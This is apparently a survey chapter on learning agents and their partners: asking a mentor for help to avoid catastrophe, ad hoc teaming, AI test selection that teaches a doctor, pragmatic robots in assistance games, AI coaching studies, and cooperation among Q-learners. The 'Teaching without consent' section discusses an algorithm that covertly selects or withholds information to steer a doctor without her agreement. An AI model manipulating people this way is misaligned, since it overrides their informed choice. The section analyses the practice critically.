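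Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that may cause a catastrophe in any round, meaning any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. Multiplying these probabilities across all rounds gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

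Average performance is a poor guide to safety because the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe in each round multiply. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round averages only 0.001 below perfect, however long it runs. But its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is 37%, and its chance of getting through 10,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. A 100-round evaluation would usually include no catastrophe.

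Plaut and colleagues want the agent's total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds. They prove that this is impossible in general, even under *local generalization*, the assumption that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For any agent that asks less and less often, there is a case where the mentor always avoids catastrophe but the agent's chance of causing one approaches 100%.

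The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. It has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Local generalization keeps the risk of catastrophe from each mistake small, averaging about 0.0025% in a typical version of the construction. But the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 in 77,000.

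The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weight for each candidate policy and lowering the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent occasionally asks the mentor for help at random to keep the weights accurate. Otherwise it picks a policy according to the weights and checks whether, in a similar situation, the mentor has recommended the action that policy chooses. It takes the action if she has and asks her if she hasn't, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

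How fast the agent becomes independent depends heavily on how many features it takes to describe a situation. With m features and T rounds, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4m+1)/(4m+2)), and the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2m+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million rounds are:

| Features | Share of rounds with a question | Regret |
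|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

So when a situation has as few as ten features, an agent can meet the guarantee while asking in most rounds and still doing much worse than its mentor. The bounds cover the worst case, and an agent may do better in practice. Still, they suggest that a short trial with few questions is poor evidence that an agent can work safely alone.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) keeps the same basic rule of acting in familiar situations and asking for help in others. It also points out that the objective can represent total irreversible damage rather than the chance of a single disaster. That is closer to most partnerships, where an agent is more likely to lose its partner's trust gradually than all at once.

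The mentor in the model of Plaut and colleagues has a fixed policy and unlimited patience. Neither is likely if the mentor is also the agent's partner. For example, a customer may move to a new office. If the robot asks only in unfamiliar situations, it will keep delivering to the old office, because the situation still looks familiar.

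## Giving up performance now so that the partner learns

A cook who stops to show her assistant how to fillet a fish sends out fewer plates that evening. She already knows how, so she learns nothing herself. The lesson is worthwhile only if the assistant works better afterwards and stays long enough to make up for the lost plates.

### Leading a teammate

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, study this choice in a common-payoff game. In their example, a new Mars rover joins one sent ten years earlier. Nobody can reprogram the old rover and the two cannot talk, but the old one watches what other rovers do and adjusts. The new rover can therefore influence it only through its own actions.

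Each player has three actions, here called A, B and C, and both receive the payoff in the cell.

| | Teammate: A | Teammate: B | Teammate: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: A** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent: B** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Agent: C** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The agent and its teammate keep playing A, which earns the pair 25 points a round, although they would earn 40 if both played C. The teammate always plays the best response to the agent's previous move, so it will stay with A as long as the agent does. If the agent switches straight to C, the pair earns nothing for one round and 40 points a round after that.

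The agent does slightly better by playing B before C. It earns 10 points by playing B while the teammate is still playing A. The teammate then switches to B, and the agent switches to C and earns 33 points. From the next round on, both play C.

| Rounds played | Agent stays with A | Agent switches straight to C | Agent goes through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 75 | 65 | 68 |
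| 4 | 100 | 105 | 108 |
| 10 | 250 | 345 | 348 |

An observer who stops after three rounds will conclude that the agent should not have led, while one who stops after four will conclude that it should have. The agent's planning horizon also matters, because an agent that discounts later rounds gains from leading only if its discount factor is above about 0.56. Stone and colleagues use no discounting and assume that the game lasts long enough to make up for the loss. They note that otherwise the agent's calculation would have to include the number of rounds left.

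Leading takes longer when the teammate has a longer memory. Stone and colleagues also consider teammates that respond to the mix of the agent's last several moves. Suppose the teammate remembers 100 moves, all of them A. An agent that switches straight to C must play it for 39 rounds, earning nothing, before the teammate follows. The agent gives up 975 points in those rounds and needs another 65 rounds to earn them back.

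All of this requires the agent to know how its teammate reacts. If the teammate always plays A, the agent can do no better than to play A too. But for 39 rounds, a teammate that always plays A behaves exactly like one that remembers 100 moves. An agent that doesn't know which it has could stop teaching too soon, or keep sacrificing performance to teach a teammate that will never change.

### Teaching by example

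In Stone and Kraus (2010), *To Teach or not to Teach?*, the teammate lacks information about the world, whereas the old rover lacked a reason to change its habits. Two robots take turns collecting cans from three beaches. The newer robot, the teacher, knows the average yield of every beach and can reach the best one. The older robot, the learner, can reach only the other two. It goes to whichever has had the higher average yield so far, counting the trips it has seen the teacher make. The teacher can either collect the most cans itself or visit one of the learner's beaches so that the learner sees the result.

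In one example, the best beach yields 10 cans on average, the good beach 9 and the poor beach 5. The learner has seen one trip to each of its two beaches, and by bad luck the good one yielded 6 cans and the poor one 7. Each robot has one trip left, and the teacher goes first.

If the teacher goes to the best beach, the learner goes to the poor one, for an expected total of 10 + 5 = 15. If the teacher goes to the good beach, it expects 9 cans. If it brings back more than 8, the good beach's average rises above 7 and the learner goes there too. If this happens with probability q, the expected total is

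9 + 9q + 5(1 − q) = 14 + 4q

In the example, q is more than one half, so the total is above 16 and the teacher should demonstrate, as it should for any q above one quarter. In a last round, teaching is worthwhile when the teacher's loss (here 1 can) is less than the learner's gain (here 4) multiplied by the chance of changing the learner's mind.

The teacher could also go to the poor beach to show the learner how little it yields. Stone and Kraus prove that this is never the best choice. In the last round, the team would get at most 5 + 9 = 14 this way, but at least 10 + 5 = 15 on average if the teacher went to the best beach. When more rounds remain, a learner that overrates the poor beach will go there itself and see the low yields, while the teacher can collect from the best beach.

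For the same reason, the teacher should never demonstrate what the learner is about to do anyway. A demonstration is wasted if the learner already prefers the good beach, or if there is a beach the learner has never seen anyone visit, because the learner always tries such a beach first.

Teaching often becomes more worthwhile as the interaction gets longer, but Stone and Kraus found cases where one more round makes it a mistake. Suppose the best option averages 2.025, the good one 2 and the poor one 1, and the learner has seen one result of 3 from the good option and one of 3.4 from the poor one. In the last round, a demonstration has only a 3.6% chance of changing the learner's choice, but it is worth trying because it loses just 0.025 and could gain 1. With two rounds left, the teacher does better not to demonstrate, because the learner is about to try the poor option, whose results are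 almost always close to 1. That will lower the option's observed average to about 2.2, and the learner will switch to the good option without help. As with questions, a longer relationship makes a lesson more valuable only if the partner wouldn't learn the same thing from experience.

Opportunities to teach may be rare. With 15 rounds left in one version of the problem, teaching was the right choice in 1,300 of the 81,600 situations that could arise, or less than 2%. This percentage counts every situation equally, however unlikely, so it doesn't measure how often a teacher would teach. Stone and Kraus also tried three rules of thumb, including never teaching and teaching whenever the learner prefers the worse option, in games with 2 to 500 rounds left. None was consistently best.

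### A doctor who learns from the tests she orders

The learners so far are simple programs with known rules. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a human expert. A doctor estimates a patient's risk of infection from test results, and an algorithm selects the tests she will order. The algorithm has the correct weight for each result. The doctor uses her own weights, and each time she uses a test, her weight for it moves closer to the correct one.

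The model measures performance by the average squared error of the doctor's estimate. Leaving out a test adds the square of its correct weight to this error, while using the test adds the square of the gap between the doctor's weight and the correct one.

| Test | Correct weight | Doctor's initial weight | Error added by leaving it out | Error added by using it at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
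| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so strongly that she would do better without it. A test improves her estimate immediately only if the weight she gives it has the right sign and is less than twice the correct weight.

For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore choose tests 2 and 3, which give an error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for all three tests. Now suppose that the doctor learns a test's correct weight after using it once. If she always uses all three, her error is zero from the second patient on. If she never uses test 1, she never learns to interpret it, and her error stays at 0.09.

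| Patients seen | Total error, all three tests | Total error, tests 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2525 | 0.0925 |
| 2 | 0.2525 | 0.1825 |
| 3 | 0.2525 | 0.2725 |
| 10 | 0.2525 | 0.9025 |

Teaching adds 0.16 to the error on the first patient and saves 0.09 on every later one, so its total error is lower when there are three or more patients. If the algorithm discounts later patients, teaching is better when the discount factor is above 0.64.

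Real doctors probably learn more slowly. Noti and colleagues also describe a gradual learner who keeps a fixed share of the error in her weight each time she uses a test. Applying their formula to the same doctor gives:

| Share of the error left in her weight after each use | Teaching is better from | Teaching is better for discount factors above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Patient 3 | 0.64 |
| 50% | Patient 4 | 0.70 |
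| 90% | Patient 14 | 0.90 |

An evaluation with ten patients would favour teaching the two faster learners but not the slowest, although all three end up with almost no error.

#### What holds in general

Noti and colleagues prove three results for any number of tests, with or without a limit on how many the doctor can use per patient. They assume that her weights always move towards the correct values and that what she learns about one test doesn't affect the others.

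Some optimal plan uses the same tests for every patient, so if test 1 is worth teaching, the algorithm loses nothing by teaching it from the first patient. This is a little surprising, since human teachers usually begin with something easier. It probably follows from the assumption that tests are independent, so that learning an easy test never makes a hard one easier to learn.

The second result concerns patience. As the discount factor rises, the best set of tests becomes more informative or stays the same, and once the discount factor passes some threshold below 1, the best set is the most informative one that the limit allows. The third is a similar result about the speed of learning. If two doctors start with the same weights and one learns faster, the best set for the faster learner is at least as informative as the best set for the other.

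The algorithm requires detailed information about the doctor to use these results, including her initial weights and how fast she learns. Noti and colleagues show that a mistake about her learning speed distorts a test's estimated value in proportion to the square of her initial error on that test. In the example, the distortion is a hundred times as large for test 1 as for test 3. The algorithm's estimates are therefore most likely to be wrong for the tests about which the doctor has the most to learn.

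### When the human is the teacher

In an assistance game the roles are reversed, and the human can benefit from working less efficiently to show the assistant her goal. Suppose a cook wants her storeroom sorted in one of two ways, by ingredient or by date, and her robot assistant thinks both equally likely. She puts away the first jar, and the robot puts away the rest overnight. She can put her jar on the nearest shelf, which is right under either system, or take an extra minute to put it on a farther shelf that is right only under the system she wants.

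If she uses the nearest shelf, the robot has to guess. Half the time it guesses wrong, and she has to spend ten seconds moving each jar the next day. That averages five seconds per jar, so the longer walk is worth it if there are more than twelve jars.

A cook working alone would never make that walk. Older methods for learning goals from behaviour, known as inverse optimal control or inverse reinforcement learning, assume the person acts as if she were alone. An assistance game also allows for people who act partly to inform the robot.

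*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a building task to show that a robot that ignores this possibility can become impossible to correct. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will place one more, the person first. She wants either a square, with both remaining blocks beside the stack, or an L shape, with one beside it and one on top.

Suppose the robot initially gives the square a probability of 20%, and the person, who does want a square, puts her block beside the stack. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone reasons as follows. Someone who wants a square would certainly do this, and someone who wants an L would do it half the time, since either order works. The probability of a square is now

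0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks an L more likely, so it puts its block on top and finishes an L. If she had put her own block on top, a square would have been impossible, so she cannot get one either way. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the square is below one third, however rational it assumes her to be.

The paper's alternative is a *pragmatic* robot, which interprets her action as a deliberate signal. Its reasoning has four steps:

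1. It imagines a person who acts as if alone.
2. It imagines a naive robot that learns from such a person, as above, but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when it is surer of the goal.
3. It imagines a *pedagogic* person who knows she is working with this naive robot. If she wants an L, she puts her block on top, because the naive robot will then be certain what she wants. If she wants a square, she puts it beside the stack.
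4. It assumes that its actual partner is this pedagogic person, so a block beside the stack means a square.

The person loses nothing by signalling, because both orders are equally good for an L. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces what the pair can achieve. The storeroom doesn't meet the second condition, because the signal there takes an extra minute.

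The signal can also be weak. If the imagined naive robot never made mistakes, it would build an L after either move, so a person who wants an L would have no reason to prefer either move. As its mistakes become rarer, the signal depends on people responding to ever smaller differences between the moves. With the 20% starting belief, the pragmatic robot builds a square only if it predicts that people who want an L will put their block beside the stack less than a quarter of the time.

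If people don't signal, the pragmatic robot can do worse than the naive one. Suppose that 20% of users want a square, and that those who want an L choose between the two orders at random. If each robot starts every task with the same beliefs, the naive one always builds an L and fails 20% of users. The pragmatic one builds a square whenever the first block goes beside the stack, so it fails half of those who want an L, or 40% of all users. But users who want an L can learn to put the first block on top, and the pragmatic robot then stops failing them. The naive robot will still build an L for users who want a square, whatever they learn.

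A short trial with new users could therefore favour the naive robot, while a longer one could favour the pragmatic robot. The paper acknowledges earlier doubts about robots that depend on people meaning to teach them, but argues that such robots at least respond more to what people do. Its results are all calculations, with no human participants, so it is unclear how quickly people would learn to signal.

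### How help affects what people do later

Help can affect people's later choices more than their current one. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines, with 30 pulls in each game. Before every pull, the player named a machine, saw a program's suggestion and then made a final choice. Players switched to the suggested machine in only about 4% of pulls. Even so, the machines they named before seeing a suggestion depended on which program was advising them, so the suggestions seem to have gradually changed how people played.

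A program's results on its own were a poor guide to how much it helped people. Regret here is measured against what the best machine would have paid on average. People playing alone had an average regret of 23. UCB, a program that adds a bonus to machines it has rarely tried, also had a regret of 23 on its own. A second program, which reduces that bonus to zero by the last pull, had a regret of 22. Yet people did 6 points better on average with the second program than with UCB, and it was the only program that improved on their unaided results.

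A third program nearly always picked the machine with the best average so far. Its own regret was 36, but people did about as well with it as with UCB. Pandya and colleagues suggest that people do best with a program that explores similarly to how they do. This evidence is old, comes from very simple programs, and covers performance only while people still had the program's help.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) measured what people could do alone after working with an AI coach. In the first study, 139 people solved a Connect Four puzzle with the coach and then a similar one alone. In the second, 111 people solved an Othello endgame with the coach and then two more alone, while a comparison group of 100 solved all three without it. The coach, the language model GPT-5.5, had access to the best next move, and its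 instructions allowed it to give the answer to anyone who asked.

The score in Othello is the number of discs a player holds at the end, out of 64. With the coach, people averaged 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for the comparison group. In the later puzzles, without the coach, people who had used it were ahead by only 0.25 discs (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09), so it gave no reliable benefit afterwards. It did raise people's confidence, as those who had used it rated their success in the later puzzles higher than the comparison group did.

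Conversation style was related to later performance. Li and colleagues counted how many of each person's messages included their own reasoning, such as a move they were considering, and how many asked directly for a move. The table shows how both counts correlated with the Othello scores.

| Share of messages that | Score with the coach | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the person's own reasoning | −0.05 | +0.36 |
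| Ask for a move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who asked for moves tended to score better in the assisted puzzle and worse later. The two scores had a correlation of −0.31, so ranking people by the assisted puzzle alone would tend to put them in the wrong order. People who explained their reasoning in at least 40% of their messages later held 1.8 discs more than the comparison group.

The coach's replies followed the same pattern. People did better later if their coach more often described the state of the board (a correlation of 0.23) and worse if their coach more often named the best move (−0.24).

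Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that explaining one's reasoning causes better performance later. People chose how to talk to the coach, and those who think hard about the board may be more likely both to explain themselves and to learn. Adjusting for skill measured before the coach became available didn't change the result. But the measures were one move, the person's confidence in it and a self-rating, and they barely predicted later scores even in the comparison group.

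Li and colleagues showed one causal link. When they rewrote people's messages as direct requests for a move and reran them, the coach gave more direct answers. They did not test whether this would have changed what anyone learned.

Their study also tested performance only after a short delay, since the unassisted puzzles came in the same session. They cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which people with unrestricted access to a language model performed better while they had it but worse afterwards. A version designed to tutor avoided much of this harm. The Othello study found no such reduction on average, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task and on how people use the help.

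User satisfaction ratings are unlikely to reveal the difference. One player, whose unassisted score tied for the highest in the study, called the coach unhelpful because it kept telling the player to think about the opponent's options. A developer who relied on these ratings might remove the behaviour that helps people learn.

### Teaching without consent

The doctor example also raises an ethical objection. With all three tests, the expected error for the first patient is 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 the doctor would have achieved with no tests. Only later patients benefit, and neither the first patient nor the doctor has agreed to the exchange. In the model, the doctor may follow the algorithm because she trusts it or because her patient's insurer pays only for the tests it recommends. Whoever deploys the algorithm chooses its discount factor and so decides how much accuracy to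 give up to teach her, which could be paternalistic even if the teaching works.

Noti and colleagues discuss manipulation mostly in the opposite case, when an algorithm withholds an informative test because the doctor can't interpret it yet. They see no formal difference between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating her, because both mean adapting to her limits and giving her less information. They think how we judge it depends on the context. Introducing a doctor to a new blood test seems reasonable to them, but leading her to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives does not. They think manipulation may be a greater concern when the decision is yes or no, because the algorithm could select information that pushes her across the threshold.

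But the size of the stakes doesn't settle whether she should have a say. A doctor who retires next month has good reason to refuse even a harmless lesson. The model also leaves out the most obvious alternative, telling her that she gives test 1 too much weight. If she believed it, she could correct the weighting without misjudging anyone. Stone and colleagues had to rule out communication to make leading necessary, so an assistant that can talk has much less excuse for teaching in secret.

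An explanation may not replace practice, and some people will want to learn by making their own mistakes. But the assistant can also ask whether a person wants to learn or just wants the job done, since in an assistance game it is supposed to find out what she wants. This defence covers only teaching that makes her beliefs more accurate, not steering her towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

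## When self-interested learners come to cooperate

An agent that teaches its partner in a common-payoff game can count on the partner to use the lesson for their shared benefit. In a mixed-motive game such as the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that learns how the agent behaves may use that knowledge to exploit the agent. Two self-interested learners can still come to cooperate, but less often than one would expect from the payoffs alone.

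### When cooperation pays

Game theorists label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). Both get R (reward) if they both cooperate and P (punishment) if they both defect. In the game used so far, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0.

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, so it cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates earns

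R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

If it defects in the first round instead, it gets T once. After that its partner always defects, so the agent does best to defect too, for P a round:

T + γP/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting terms gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here the threshold for γ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. With γ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection 5.67. Waiting before defecting doesn't help, because the agent faces the same choice in every round until it defects.

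The agent also has to know that its partner plays grim trigger. If the partner instead always defects, an agent that opens by cooperating and then copies its partner's previous move scores 1 point less than it would by always defecting, because it gets S instead of P in the first round. Whether that risk is worthwhile depends on how much the agent would gain from a grim-trigger partner.

| Discount factor | Gain from cooperating with grim trigger | Lowest probability of grim trigger at which cooperating pays |
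|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 6% |

An agent whose discount factor only just meets the condition should therefore cooperate only if it is almost certain about its partner.

### What a learner sees when it explores

A learner usually starts without such knowledge and has to learn by trial and error. A standard method is *Q-learning*, which the Hanabi learners also used. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each situation. The situation is typically what both players did in the last round. The estimate is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each round, the agent updates the estimate for the action it took, moving it part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate for the new situation. It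 usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by choosing at random.

Suppose two Q-learners with γ = 0.9 have been defecting for a long time, so defection has an estimated value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for each. If one cooperates while the other defects, it gets 0 and then goes back to defecting. Its estimate for cooperation moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is less than 10.

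Both learners have to cooperate in the same round to discover anything better. If each explores in 10% of rounds and half of its random moves are cooperative, this happens about once in 400 rounds. Each learner cooperates alone 19 times as often. A round of mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, but an agent that moves its estimate 15% of the way toward that value would raise it only from 9 to 9.45, so one such round isn't enough.

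Exploration can also destroy cooperation, because the partner can't distinguish a random defection from a deliberate one. Suppose both players use a version of grim trigger that remembers only the last round, and each explores by picking a random action in 10% of rounds. While they are cooperating, one of them defects by accident about every ten rounds. Both then keep defecting until they happen to cooperate in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average. Over a long run, they cooperate together in only 2.5% of rounds.

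A more forgiving strategy is *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, both players normally defect once and then cooperate again. With the same amount of exploration, both cooperate in 82% of rounds.

But a punishment that lasts one round is a weaker deterrent. A player who defects gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so cooperating pays only if

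γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

In the standard game the threshold is 2/2 = 1, so no discount factor below 1 is enough. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would be one third.

### Q-learners and people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 50 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 25 for mutual defection (P) and 12 for cooperating with a defector (S). The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For people, the discount factor was the probability that a match would continue after each round.

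Each pair of Q-learners trained together until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion. The researchers then switched off learning and scored the next 1,000 rounds. They did this with 1,000 pairs for each version. They also ran four versions with 240 people in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, where participants changed partners after each match. The human results for the other eight versions came from earlier experiments. The table shows the share of moves that were cooperative.

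| Discount factor | Q-learners, reward 32 | People, reward 32 | Q-learners, reward 40 | People, reward 40 | Q-learners, reward 48 | People, reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 21% | 3% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 19% | 0.4% | 60% | 31% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 36% | 39% | 80% | 66% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 52% | 55% | 83% | 60% | 88% |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, with a discount factor of 0.75 and a reward of 40. In that game, cooperating with a partner who plays grim trigger earns more than defecting at any discount factor above 0.4, and opening with cooperation is worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays grim trigger is at least 27%. So the Q-learners failed to match people's cooperation in a game where cooperating could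 be profitable and was not especially risky.

Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do better in difficult games than Q-learners, which start with only a table of value estimates, because people can infer each other's intentions and have been learning to cooperate all their lives.

More exploration increased cooperation only where cooperating was already attractive. In the main experiment, each entry in the Q-learners' table got about 20 random trials. With 1,000 random trials per entry, Q-learners cooperated slightly more than people did at a discount factor of 0.95 with rewards of 40 and 48. But at 0.9 with a reward of 40, the Q-learners' cooperation rate fell from 39% to about 20%.

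The cooperation rates also don't show which strategies the players used. Many Q-learners cooperated only after both players had defected, a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. Two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their cooperation rate is 50%. The strategy had been learned by 64% of Q-learners when the discount factor was 0.95 and the reward was 48. People in the new experiments mostly used grim trigger and tit-for-tat, including more forgiving versions of both.

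Part of the difference could have come from training each Q-learner with a single permanent partner. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared when the researchers instead rematched Q-learners at random in groups of ten, as in the laboratory. But cooperation also fell below 10% in every version except the two with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48.

The evaluation window matters here too. The human averages include every round, while the algorithms' averages exclude all training. At the start of training, before they have learned anything, Q-learners choose every move at random and so cooperate about half the time. If they were scored only on that stage, they would appear more cooperative than people in five of the twelve versions.

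### When cooperation is stable

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive conditions under which cooperation is stable, meaning that after a small disturbance to the estimates of learners who already cooperate, further learning brings them back. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. The last column uses b = 5 and c = 1.

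| Setting and strategy | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same two players meet repeatedly and use grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ > 0.20 |
| The same two players meet repeatedly and use win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.25 |
| Players change partners, see a partner's reputation with probability q, and cooperate only with those they consider good | γq > c/b | γ > 0.22 for q = 0.9 |
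| Any defection lowers the benefit from b to a smaller b′ until both cooperate again, and both players always cooperate | γ > c/(b − b′) | γ > 0.33 for b′ = 2 |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, two cooperators each get 5 − 1 = 4 a round. A player who defects gets 5, a gain of 1, but both players then defect in the next round and get 0, a loss of 4. Cooperating is better if 4γ is greater than 1, so γ must exceed 0.25.

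The same approach covers larger groups. Suppose k players can each pay into a fund, which is multiplied by r in good times and by a smaller r′ in bad times and then divided equally. Each defector makes bad times more likely, and good times return only when everyone cooperates. Universal cooperation is stable if

k < r + γ(r − r′)

provided that γ(r − r′) is at least 1. With r = 2.8 and r′ = 1.2, a group of four needs a discount factor above 0.75, and a group of five can't sustain cooperation at any discount factor.

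These conditions don't determine whether learners will reach cooperation, since mutual defection can be stable in the same games. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, learners that started in defection moved to win-stay, lose-shift, but the discount factor was 0.999, far above the 0.25 that the condition requires. The learners escaped defection because each updated its estimates from a limited sample of rounds, and chance variation in these samples sometimes made cooperation look better than defection. In another game where cooperation and defection are both stable, learners that used smaller samples escaped defection faster.

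An experiment by Kasberger and colleagues shows that learners may rarely cooperate even when a cooperative strategy is stable. In the game with the largest gap, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor is above (50 − 40)/(40 − 25), or about 0.67. The discount factor was 0.75, yet Q-learners cooperated in less than 1% of rounds.

Caring more about the future doesn't help every cooperative strategy either. Geng and colleagues found that grim trigger becomes unstable when the discount factor γ is high and exploration is rare, probably because a patient player does better after a breakdown to keep offering cooperation in the hope that its partner will cooperate by accident. Tit-for-tat isn't stable at any discount factor. When γ is greater than c/b, the best response to it is to cooperate unconditionally, and unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit.

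### Which outcome lasts longer

Learners that never stop exploring may move back and forth between cooperation and defection. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore ask what share of the time such learners spend in each.

They estimate this by comparing how firmly a learner prefers the action that each strategy requires. If both players always defect, cooperating for one round loses P − S. If both use win-stay, lose-shift, defecting for one round loses γ(R − P) but gains T − R. The smaller the net loss, the more easily random fluctuations can lead a learner to change its strategy. With almost no exploration, cooperation should therefore last longer than defection if γ(R − P) − (T − R) is greater than P − S, or

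γ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P)

If the players explore in a share ε of rounds, the condition becomes

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / [(1 − ε)(2(R − P) − ε(T + R − P − S))]

The thresholds below are for T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Cooperating with grim trigger pays | Cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift pays | Cooperation should outlast defection, almost no exploration | Cooperation should outlast defection, 10% exploration |
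|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | Never | Never | Never |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

In the standard game, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to make cooperation with grim trigger worthwhile, but the formula predicts that no discount factor will lead learners to spend most of their time cooperating.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each combination ten times for 200 million rounds. They scored it with macro F1, which counts missed cases and false alarms and gives the two outcomes equal weight. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

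The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would occur in at least half of the rounds, but only between 0.6 and 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would.

The score is lower partly because even two players using win-stay, lose-shift keep exploring and so don't always cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore divided the cooperation rate by the rate such a pair would reach.

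| Share of rounds with exploration | Mutual cooperation between two win-stay, lose-shift players | Mutual cooperation needed for a normalised rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 41% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% |

Two learners that explore in 20% of rounds and both cooperate in 40% of all rounds have a normalised rate of 60%, so they now count as cooperative. With this definition, the formula's score rises to between 0.7 and 0.9.

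Normalising makes sense when judging what the players have learned, since otherwise they lose credit for accidents that their designer built in. But the benchmark is the same strategy that Meylahn and Schäfer used to derive the formula, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the test to the theory. They conclude that the formula predicts when mutual defection stops dominating better than it predicts full cooperation. A normalised rate also does not measure how the partner fares. If mutual cooperation occurs in 40% of rounds, the partner benefits from it in only 40% of rounds, whatever the benchmark.

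With high discount factors, runs that began with different estimates sometimes still had different long-run rates even after 200 million rounds, so the main test used discount factors of at most 0.85.

### Agents that expect their partner to learn

Ordinary Q-learners treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. A *learning-aware* agent accounts for its partner's learning, so it can choose a move partly for its effect on what the partner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, train such agents by having them plan over many matches.

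One match with a fixed number of rounds is an *inner episode*. A naive learner remembers only the current match when it chooses a move, and it updates its policy after each match. The learning-aware agent plays a sequence of matches with the same partner and remembers all of them, so it can observe how the partner changes. It updates its policy only at the end of the sequence. Its reward is only its own total payoff over all the matches.

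The training method is a *policy gradient*, which makes an action more likely in future if high rewards followed it. It is hard to decide which rewards to credit to which action. A naive learner usually plays several copies of each match in parallel and updates on all of them together. A single move by its partner therefore has only a small effect on what the naive learner learns, but that effect carries over into every copy of the next match.

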